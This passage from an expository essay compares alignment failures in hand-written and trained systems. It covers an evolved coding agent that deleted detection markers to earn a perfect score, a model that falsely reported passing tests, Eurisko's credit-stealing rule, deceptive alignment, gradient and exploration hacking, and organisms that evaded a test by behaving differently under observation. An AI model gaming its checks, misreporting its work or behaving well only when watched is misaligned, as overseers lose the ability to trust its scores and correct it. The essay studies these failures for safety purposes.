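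In an often-told episode, one of Eurisko's rules called for deleting all machine-made rules. That rule was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first deleted. If it had survived longer, it could have removed most of what Eurisko had learned about heuristics, even though no one had changed what Eurisko was supposed to achieve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

It is hardly ever possible to prove that a change to real software will improve it. Even an extra testing tool, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent, could confuse the language model that has to use it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. The system tries out a rewrite and measures whether the new version performs better.

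The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change. In the main experiment it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the surrounding code evolves, in a loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
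2. The parent examines logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent implements the improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on benchmark tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task, using a language model to select the best one.

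This is a much better record than Eurisko's. A language model contains far more programming knowledge than Eurisko did. The loop also discards agents that can no longer edit code, and it can return to an older agent if a series of changes goes badly. In a comparison run without the archive, the system always built on its latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that benchmark gains in such systems don't by themselves establish safety or generality. There is some evidence that this system's gains generalize. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never been tested on during evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the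 original code solved 19.0%. These gains would be hard to explain if the evolved code had only exploited quirks of one benchmark.

### The agent that removed the markers

A smaller experiment in the same paper went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could evolve code to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. The model had sometimes done this when the conversation got very long, and in one case it had reported that six tests passed when it had run none.

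They detected the false reports by looking for special markers, which an agent's code put around the record of each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned one point on a task if it showed no such imitation, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

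Over 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 with genuine improvements, some of which removed invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that added the markers and switched to a different format for recording tool use. The detector could no longer find any markers in the model's text, so it reported no false tool calls even though the underlying problem remained.

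The instructions had told the agent not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from it, because they had found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checks. The changed code isn't enough to tell whether the model meant to cheat. A comment in it describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format", which a programmer might write while tidying up. As with GenProg's deletions, the score rewarded the result regardless of the reason for it.

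The agent changed the evaluation but left the written objective untouched. It couldn't read or edit the scoring function, but it could edit the code that produced the function's input, so hiding and protecting the objective was not enough. A sturdier design would record tool use in code the agent can't edit, such as the program that runs the tools. The case is a single example from a run with three tasks per agent, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

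Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in their agents. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every code change, which made it possible to find out how agent 114 got its score. They also warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over many generations if the benchmark misses something people care about.

### What later systems made editable

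Several successors change how the search chooses or combines agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the performance of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants) instead of the agent's own score alone, so a mediocre agent can be a good parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which selects two parents at a time and pools their code changes and logs. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, has no separate evolution phase and modifies its tools while it works on a task.

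The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. Another successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes that procedure part of the editable program, so the system can also improve the way it improves itself. The system added features such as a persistent memory and a record of its own performance.

On coding tasks, the new system improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The two differed on tasks for which the original was not designed. In predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, the new system had a median score of 0.71 on unseen papers, and the original scored 0. The zero overstates the difference, because the starting agent failed simply by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the original that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, and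 the new system's lead over it was not statistically significant.

In its main experiments, *Hyperagents* still kept the evaluation and the choice of parents outside the editable code. It notes that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify those parts too, and reports preliminary experiments with an editable rule for choosing parents. An editable evaluation would be a much bigger step, because an agent could then simply write in a perfect score. Agent 114 had to get its perfect score indirectly, by changing its own logs.

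## Inner-alignment failures that require a training process

All the failures described so far can happen in a system with a hand-written objective. Inner-alignment failures require a process that tries many candidate programs, or many settings of one program, and keeps whatever gets good results. A system built without such a process can't have these failures in their original form, though it can have failures closely related to some of them.

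### One maze, three systems

In one version of the red-door maze, every maze has one exit, and in every maze used for training or testing, that exit is a red door. Three systems solve these mazes. One is an agent trained with a reward for reaching the exit. The other two are hand-written planners that search a map for the shortest path to a square that passes a goal test. Planner A tests whether the square is the exit, and planner B tests whether it is a red door.

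All three solve every maze. They then face a new maze with a blue exit and a red door that leads to a closet. The table covers the case where the trained agent has learned to seek red doors, which its reward allowed but did not require.

| System | Where it goes | Score by its own criterion | Score by the written objective | Value to people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | Closet | 1 | 0 | 0 | Inner alignment |
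| Planner A | Exit | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Planner B | Closet | 1 | 1 | 0 | Specification |

The trained agent and planner B end up in the same closet, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. But the agent learned the wrong goal in training, even though its engineers wrote the right reward. Planner B's error was in the test its author wrote, perhaps after inferring the same wrong goal from the same mazes.

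The remedies differ too. A one-line edit to Planner B's goal test fixes the goal for every maze, because the search returns only paths that end at a square that passes that test. Adding a maze with a blue exit to the test set would reveal the mistake but leave the planner unchanged. Training the agent on that maze helps correct it, because the training penalizes going to the closet. The agent could still learn another wrong goal, such as reaching any painted door, so the engineers have to keep looking for mazes where the right goal and the wrong ones lead to different behavior.

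*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for a failure in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal. To distinguish this from a badly specified reward, the paper suggests scoring the failed behavior by the reward the engineers wrote. A high score means the reward was wrong, and a low score means the agent was pursuing something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both errors can occur together. For example, engineers might reward red doors by mistake, and the agent might then learn to approach anything red.

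### Selection from data, in a system anyone can read

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces the failure to the choice among many possible settings, rather than to the opacity of neural networks. When several settings score equally well on the training data, as in the red-door mazes, which one the learner ends up with depends on chance and on its inductive biases, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Planner A has only one setting, so this choice never arises.

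Their flight-booking example contains no neural network. An assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the highest-scoring flight. It learns the three weights from two past choices by a user named Alice, who prefers cheap flights, dislikes flying at night and strongly dislikes stops. Both times, she picked the only non-stop flight on offer.

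The table shows one of those choices, then a new one made up for illustration. Alice's true weights for cost, stops and night are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant has learned 1, −5 and 2.

| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
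| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | **−4** | 4 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | **11** |

The learned weights correctly predict both of Alice's past choices. But when both flights are non-stop, the weights favor the expensive night flight, which is the worst option for her.

People wrote the assistant's search and can read its weights, but it still has a learned objective, because a process that selects by performance set those weights. Selection from data, rather than opacity, therefore makes the failure possible. Readable weights would still help a great deal, because someone could quickly see that a positive weight on cost looks wrong and correct it by hand.

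### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They list two prerequisites: training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common, so whether the failure occurs depends largely on which goal is easier for the agent to learn.

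In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, skillfully avoiding obstacles on the way. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the red-door maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape, and the agent couldn't have learned from the training reward whether they did.

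Shah and colleagues added a case that nobody had designed to go wrong. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the team substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it received a penalty for each wrong sphere and could observe those penalties. It did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

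They also gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples in which the model asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression containing them. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?"

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not how often. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display it. The experiments also don't show that the agents were searching for plans that served an internal goal, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

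*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for high average reward with training that minimizes the worst regret. Regret is the difference between the best reward available in a maze and the reward the agent got. Suppose the exit is blue in one training maze in a thousand and red in the rest. An agent that always goes to red doors loses only 0.001 of its average reward, which training may never correct. Its regret in the blue-exit maze is 1, the highest possible, so minimizing the worst regret requires correcting it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it minimizes the worst regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that the theorem calls for. The guarantee also requires that training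 can generate the blue-exit maze.

A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice or even unpopular aesthetic preferences, can become misaligned across a broad range of subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this effect alongside goal misgeneralization. The change in behavior doesn't establish that the model has one internal objective that changed, but it does point to a practical advantage of written objectives. Changing planner B's goal test from "is a red door" to "is the exit" has no effect on any other term in its objective.

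### Three ways to look aligned

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. They distinguish proxy alignment, approximate alignment and suboptimality alignment.

In **proxy alignment**, the system pursues something that correlates with the base objective during training, as the agent that seeks red doors does. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot's objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and it behaves well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

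Training may favor proxies because they require less computation. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury slightly lowered their chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. A simple proxy may also develop earlier in training because it needs fewer supporting parts than the full objective.

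No such proxy can form inside planner A. But programmers are under the same pressure to save work, which is why the delivery company counted parcels marked as delivered instead of checking whether customers had received them. In an engineered system, the proxy is in the written objective, and the result is specification gaming.

**Approximate alignment.** A network may be too small to represent the base objective exactly, so even the best version it can learn is slightly inaccurate. This failure requires a learned copy of the objective, and an engineered planner uses the original. Its programmers may still replace a slow calculation with a faster estimate, as AlphaEvolve's users did with integrals, but then the estimate is the written objective.

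In **suboptimality alignment**, a system has the wrong goal but behaves well because it is bad at pursuing it. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans until it learns that this is false. In another, the system at first knows only a simple, harmless strategy for pursuing its goal, but later discovers a complicated, harmful one.

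### When weak search hides a wrong objective

Suboptimality alignment doesn't depend on where the wrong goal came from, so engineered systems have a structural analogue of it, which is a failure with the same causal pattern as an inner-alignment failure but without a learned objective.

Suppose planner B looks for the quickest way to reach a red door and can handle objects. Every maze has a closet and a pot of red paint near the start. Walking to the exit takes 20 steps, while painting the closet door red and going to it takes 8, so the painting plan ranks higher under the written objective. The planner always considers walking to the exit, along with 1,000 other plans chosen at random. Each random plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the painting plan.

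The planner tries 50,000 random plans across 50 test mazes. The chance that it never finds the painting plan is about 61%, so the wrong objective will probably pass every test. If the company then buys hardware that can try a million plans per maze, the planner will miss the painting plan only about once in 22,000 mazes. The upgrade doesn't change the objective, and it makes the planner better at its task by every measure the company wrote down.

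Like a faster search, a better world model can make a flawed objective more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned reward model. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the agent's model of how the world changes can make its behavior worse, because it plans more competently toward the wrong goal. The same reasoning applies if the bias is in a formula that a programmer wrote.

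Testing a planner with far more search than it will have in use is a sensible precaution. With 100,000 random plans per maze, the 50 tests would expose the painting plan about 50 times on average. This works only if the company can run the extra search and the tests contain the same opportunities as the real world, including paint.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for a mesa-optimizer to become deceptively aligned, that is, to behave well in training in order to keep a different goal:

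1. Its objective extends across parameter updates, so it cares what happens after training has changed it.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular base objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does.

The original example uses two corners of a grid, but the same arithmetic works in the maze. A trained agent's goal is to reach as many red doors as possible over five mazes, each with a blue exit and a red closet door. Training can change the agent only after the first two mazes. If the agent goes to a closet in the first maze, training corrects its goal, and it reaches only one red door. If it goes to the exit in both, training doesn't change its goal, and it can reach red doors in the other three mazes. The agent therefore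 goes to the exit until training is over, because that lets it reach more red doors.

A system that doesn't meet all the conditions has no reason to do this. If its objective covers only the present maze, it goes straight to the closet. It does the same if its model of the world doesn't include the effect of its behavior on later updates. If it predicts that the corrections will continue forever, it gains nothing by waiting.

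An engineered system has no mesa-objective, so by definition it can't be deceptively aligned, but it could meet versions of all three conditions. Suppose planner B's written objective counts red doors over all five mazes. Its world model also predicts that its author will correct the goal test if the planner enters a closet in either of the first two mazes, but won't check after that. The planner then compares the same two totals, one and three, and goes to the exit in the first two mazes. No training took place, and the author's mistake was an ordinary specification error. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) makes the general point that deception is useful to any misaligned policy under human control, whether or not anyone is still training it.

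This deception is less likely in an engineered system because somebody has to write an objective that spans several mazes and a world model that contains the author. Most planners score one task at a time on a map with no programmers in it, although a learned world model could include the programmers without anyone having put them there. The deception is also easier to expose in an engineered system. The author can read the goal test and, if the world model is readable too, see two exits followed by three closets in the stored plan. In a trained agent, both the goal and the plan would be somewhere in the network's weights and activity.

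### Gradient hacking

A deceptive system might go further and deliberately behave in ways that make gradient descent update it in a direction it prefers. Hubinger called this gradient hacking in a post of the same name. His example was a model that checks whether its objective is still intact and fails badly if it isn't. If every small change to the objective causes a failure, gradient descent should leave the objective alone.

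There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. A commenter on the post objected that the check must tolerate small changes to the objective. Gradient descent will keep moving the objective within that limit, and because its steps have a definite size, it will eventually overshoot. The model will then fail, and training can remove the check. Another commenter had tried something similar with a network that reads handwritten digits. He trained it to misread one digit as another and to have zero gradients on both, hoping that further training wouldn't correct the mistake. It did, though he hadn't tried very hard to prevent this.

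*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) reports that Hubinger no longer endorses the example. *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) argues that an ideal form of gradient descent would be extremely hard to manipulate, but that real implementations have weaknesses. For instance, a gradient hacker might survive for a long time where changes to the weights barely affect performance. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* says that convincing empirical evidence is still lacking.

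A related tactic that looks easier is for the model to never try the behavior that would earn the reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that the model tries, so this could block a change. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper on this tactic, reports that frontier language models can reason about influencing the outcome of their training if they have enough information about it. This does not mean they can do so successfully during real training.

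Both tactics work only if the system's behavior can change what it later becomes. Planners A and B don't meet this condition, because their code stays the same however they perform. Eurisko did, because its results affected the Worth scores of its rules. A rule that gets credit for other rules' work can exploit this kind of feedback without any gradient.

### Does it matter that the failure is absent by definition?

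One could object that all of this is trivial, because a system without a learned objective can't have problems with one. The system can still fail in other ways, as planner B does when it ends up in the closet. On this view, writing the objective by hand only moves the error from the inner alignment gap to the specification gap.

The absence is trivial, but where an error is determines how people can look for it before deployment. With a trained agent, they mostly have to infer the goal from behavior, and in the red-door mazes behavior doesn't reveal the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity".

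Training data can show which objective is rewarded without determining which one a system learns. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If engineers reward light, the delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a system whose objective is to press the button will behave identically to one whose objective is to produce light, so training can select either.

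A trained agent may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the wall where the coin had always been during training. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The component that chose actions seemed to have learned "move right", while the one that estimated reward seemed to have learned "reach the wall".

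Testing can narrow down the possibilities, but there may be a great many. Hubinger and colleagues treat the length of an objective in bits as a rough measure of how hard it is for training to reach. If the intended objective takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million shorter strings. To rule out a rival goal encoded by one of these strings, training must include at least one situation where that goal leads to worse results. A single well-chosen maze can rule out many rivals, but people have to know which features to vary, and each extra bit in the intended objective doubles the number of shorter strings.

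Planner A's author doesn't need to do any of this. The goal test checks whether a square is the exit, and a short argument about the search code shows that every path it returns ends at a square that passes the test. This holds even for mazes nobody has imagined, provided the map is right and the code meets the argument's assumptions. Successful test runs could not establish as much about the trained agent, however many there were.

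However, reading an objective shows what the goal is, not whether it is the right one. Someone who has only seen red exits would see no problem with "is a red door" as the test for an exit. Libtiff's developers could read all their test scripts and still relied on crude ones. An objective with thousands of terms may be readable line by line but too complex for anyone to understand as a whole. A word like "exit" may also not have its usual meaning if it refers to whatever a learned component labels as an exit.

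The flight assistant shows that a learned objective can also be readable. Trained systems could therefore offer part of what planner A does, if researchers could read a network's goal as easily as three weights. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal computation, to select models that behave well for good reasons. They caution that this selection might produce a model that deceives the tools too. Reading planner A's goal test doesn't carry this risk, because nobody selected the planner for how its code looked to an inspector.

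## Program parts that exploit the way credit is assigned

Selection by performance can also happen inside an engineered system. A program that scores its own rules and favors the high scorers may come to favor rules that get credit without doing useful work. This can happen without a neural network, and even if none of the rules contains a goal. It happened in Eurisko with a rule called H59.

### The rule that signed other rules' discoveries

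Eurisko recorded where its ideas came from. Each unit could include the name of its creator, either a person or the heuristic that had produced it. The program used such records to judge its heuristics. These judgments affected which rule it preferred when several applied to a task, because it broke ties in favor of the rule with the higher Worth.

The records worked well for catching ordinary mistakes. Eurisko once generalized a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" in its quick relevance test with an "or". The new version passed the quick test much more often than H12 had, but passed the thorough test no more often. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several rules against making similar changes.

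H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth. Lenat reports that H59 quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth, 999. His team examined it excitedly, but understood what it was doing only after monitoring it carefully.

Suppose every valuable conjecture earns each listed discoverer 10 points. A rule that helps find 3 of 20 such conjectures earns 30 points. H59 is listed on all 20 without having found any, so it earns 200, and its score rises whenever the other rules find more.

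Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't describe what it contained. H59, like the coding agent that removed its markers, had changed only the input to its score, so the protected code would have to control which rules could add names to the list, as well as the formula for Worth.

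The team could read the rule H59, its Worth and the code that used both, but reading the rule did not immediately explain its success. A line that adds a name to a list looks harmless unless the reader knows what other code does with the list. Once the team had watched H59 run, their access to all of the code helped them say exactly what was wrong.

H59's near-maximum score also gave them an unusually strong reason to investigate it. A rule that added its name to only one valuable conjecture in ten might have gone unnoticed among hundreds of others. The Worth score was as readable as anything in Eurisko, but in this case it was misleading.

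### How a useless rule gets paid

H59 tampered with a record. A rule can also get undeserved credit without tampering if the credit scheme doesn't track what each rule contributes. Contributions are hard to track when success takes many steps. In chess, for example, the losing side's last move before checkmate is usually not the one that lost the game.

The computer scientist John Holland worked on this problem in his classifier systems, which are collections of if-then rules that compete to act. In his solution, the bucket brigade, each rule pays the rule that acted before it. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analyzes a simplified version. Each rule has a strength S. All rules that match the current situation bid a fixed fraction b of their strength, and the system picks one at random, with higher bids more likely to win.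 The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and later receives the next winner's bid:

new S = S − bS + bS′

Here S′ is the strength of the next rule. For the last rule in a chain, the external reward replaces S′.

Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, b is 0.1, and each success brings a reward of 500.

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
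| After one success | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After two | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After three | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

In the first round, C gives up 10 and receives 50. In the second, C is stronger and bids 14, so B gains 4. In the third, B's higher bid begins to strengthen A. Credit moves back one rule per round, and all three strengths approach 500, where each rule gives up 50 and receives 50.

Grefenstette proves that all rules in such a chain have the same strength once payments balance. This also applies to rules that contribute nothing. If rule X makes a pointless detour after A and always ends where B can take over, X also approaches a strength of 500. Classifier systems create new rules by recombining strong ones, so X is as likely to become a parent as B.

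A harmful rule can end up stronger than a useful one. Grefenstette simulated a small game that he compares to an Othello endgame, with two possible starting positions. From the first, rule R6 makes the final move and wins by a wide margin, for a reward of 1,000. From the second, the system must choose between R4 and R5. R4 leads to a position where R6 applies again but loses, for a reward of 0, while R5 leads to a narrow win worth 300.

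R6 has only one strength value, and its wins from the first position keep that value high. R4 therefore gains a lot of strength from R6 for setting up a loss. After 1,000 games, R4's strength was 644 and R5's was 300. The system lost from the second position more often than it won, and its average reward was 526 out of a possible 650.

Grefenstette compared this with profit sharing, which waits until the end of the game and gives each rule that acted a share of the reward actually received. Under profit sharing, R4's strength fell to 4 and the average reward rose to 628. In a harder task with 288 states, profit sharing averaged 632 out of 1,000 and the bucket brigade 468, though he cautions that these results depend on settings that researchers had little experience tuning. Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues also questioned the bucket brigade in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*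 (1989), and improved performance on simple mazes by combining it with other methods.

Profit sharing doesn't solve the whole problem. It would give X full credit, since X acts in every successful run. It also needs a sensible place to end each episode, because a rule that sets up a later success gets no credit for it if another reward arrives first.

In many classifier systems, several rules are active at once and share the reward. Suppose four rules together earn 100, or 25 each. If a fifth rule becomes active just before the payment and does damage that lowers the reward to 90, it earns 18 while the system loses 10. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) call this a tragedy of the commons, in which any rule can profit by being active at the right moment.

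### The Hayek machine

In Baum and Durdanovic's own system, Hayek, each part still pays the one before it, but the rules about money and ownership are stricter. The parts are small programs that begin as random code, and each has some money. One program at a time owns the "world", the current state of the problem.

Ownership changes through auctions. Each program simulates its next actions, estimates the value of the state they would lead to, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. It then receives any reward from those actions and the winning bid in the next auction. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes programs whose money falls below their starting capital.

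Suppose one program buys the world for 2, improves it and sells it for 5. A second program improves it further and sells it for 9 to a third, which finishes the problem and collects a reward of 10. Their profits are 3, 4 and 1. A program that does nothing would struggle to profit, because to outbid the third program it must bid more than 9, say 9.5, and it can then sell the unchanged world for only 9.

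Two principles make this work.

**Money is conserved.** Each program's payment goes to another program, so the programs as a group can gain money only from the outside world. If a bug gave sellers 10% more than buyers paid, two programs could sell the world back and forth for 9 and together gain 0.9 on every sale without solving anything.

Property rights mean that everything of value has an owner, and no program can take it without the owner's consent. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Picking the winner at random, as in Grefenstette's model, breaks this rule. If a program that does nothing bids 1 against the third program's 9, it wins one time in ten. It then pays the second program 1 for the world and resells it for 9. The second program loses 4, although it did useful work. This theft neither creates nor destroys money, so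 conservation alone would not prevent it.

If both principles hold and programs make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total payment from the outside world. Hayek's programs are far from rational at first, and Baum and Durdanovic relied on the market to bankrupt those that made bad trades.

Hayek's main test was Blocks World, where it had to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks. It got a reward only for a finished copy. With a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Solving one such problem took hundreds of programs acting in turn. Without that function, Hayek solved stacks about 50 blocks high. The other learning methods tested, including neural networks and genetic programming, solved stacks of at most eight blocks.

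The team also ran versions that broke the principles. When the system picked winning bids at random, it never solved problems with more than six blocks. When programs could create money, they soon did so, and cooperation on the real problems disappeared. If a tax on computing time drained too much money, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. Baum and Durdanovic give few figures for the experiments with money, but they mention that bugs in their code had allowed money creation more than once. So Hayek also depends on correct bookkeeping code that its programs cannot change.

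In another version of Hayek, programs could earn money by creating other programs. This resembles Eurisko's credit for discoverers, except that creators received a share of the profits their creations made. After a week, this version performed 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the creators' programs with mutated ones. But it was no better than the simpler Hayek, because the creating programs took so long to run.

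Fair payment doesn't guarantee that the system finds good parts. Hayek learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, then stopped improving because the next useful piece of code was too long to find. Fair payment also can't correct a reward that is given for the wrong result.

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposes enforcing market rules in software as if they were laws of physics, so that programs cannot steal. It also suggests unforgeable names. Ownership of the records would have stopped H59, but unforgeable names would not have, because H59 put its own name on other rules' work.

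Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair experiment in which ownership would also have helped. One candidate program deleted the files containing the correct outputs, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors.

Cheats can die out even without such rules. *Comparative Ecology* discusses Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. Programs that always cheated did well at first by exploiting those that always cooperated. They died out after their victims became rare, because the program Tit for Tat could detect when another program had cheated and cheat in return. Eurisko's other rules had no comparable way to respond to H59.

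A recent system, *Economy of Minds*, applies Baum's design to language models. Its agents share one frozen model but have different prompts, bids and amounts of money. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes its use on tasks including mathematics, finance and hardware design. These agents start with far more knowledge than Hayek's random code, so they would probably be better at finding mistakes in the payment rules.

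### Programs that evolved to pass a test

Selection can also favor programs that behave well only when something is checking them. Lehman and colleagues report a case from Charles Ofria, who helped develop Avida, a platform for evolving small programs that copy themselves. Ofria was studying how these programs cope with high mutation rates. Programs that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster, but he wanted to study resistance to harmful mutations without this advantage.

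He therefore paused the system at each mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then unexpectedly started to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the normal environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They appeared not to replicate at all, so they passed the test, and they replicated quickly once back in the normal environment.

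Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and can still benefit from it later.

Repeating the test would catch most of these organisms, since only about one in a thousand would pass ten times in a row. But an organism that performed the task 5% of the time would still have a 60% chance of passing all ten tests, though it would also benefit less. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and immediately deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

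### The likeness to deceptive alignment and gradient hacking

These cases resemble deceptive alignment (behaving well in training to preserve a different goal) and gradient hacking (deliberately steering one's own training), two of the inner-alignment concerns.

| Case | Cause | Visible behavior | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H59 | Rules could edit the record that determined their credit | A very high score for no obvious reason | Code that the rules can't modify |
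| R4 in the bucket brigade | Payments didn't depend on the final result of the rule's action | High strength despite lost games | Payment by actual results |
| Ofria's organisms | Selection used a test that differed from normal conditions | Slow or no replication in the test, fast replication outside it | Measurement in the normal environment |
| Deceptive alignment | A learned goal, combined with a model of training | Good behavior in training, possibly bad behavior later | Detecting the goal inside the network, or preventing it from forming |
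| Gradient hacking | A learned goal, combined with a way to influence updates | Behavior chosen for its effect on training | Training that the system can't influence |

The behavior of Ofria's organisms comes closest to deceptive alignment. Someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that the selection against fast replication was working. H59 is closer to gradient hacking, because its actions changed the process for choosing which rules to favor. In both cases, the people running the system had to look beyond the score they were using.

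The causes are very different. H59 was a rule that added a name to a list. It did not plan, and it had no model of Eurisko and no preference for a high Worth. The organisms halted in response to certain inputs, without representing what the test was for. Their ancestors had varied at random, and the test had removed those that replicated quickly under observation.

This matters when people change the test. An exploit spreads by selection only if some variant happens to use it and then does well. When Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms that had relied on recognizing the old ones lost their advantage, and new behavior had to evolve. A deceptively aligned system could in principle recognize a new test on first seeing it and work out how to pass. It could also object to a safeguard before anyone installed it, whereas H59 did nothing to stop Lenat from adding protected code.

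H59 also differs from a gradient hacker because its trick raised its own score, while a gradient hacker would be trying to preserve or change a goal and might accept a lower score to do so. H59's method wouldn't work on gradient descent unless the network could edit its training code. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the score, so there is no list of contributors for part of the network to add itself to.

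Simple reinforcement learning is more like profit sharing because it can strengthen every action in a successful episode, including useless ones. This can preserve a bad habit without any attempt to influence training.

Selection can produce behavior that looks deceptive without any plan behind it, so such behavior is weak evidence that a system has a plan. Ofria's organisms had no hidden goal, yet they defeated his test. The designers of a system that selects its own parts therefore need to know both whether any part has a goal and how each part can affect the score that keeps it in the system.

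## Goals that change meaning and agents among the hypotheses

A written objective refers to things in the system's model of the world, such as parcels or exits. If the system replaces that model with a better one, the objective may refer to something else, or to nothing, even though nobody has edited it.

### Ontological crises

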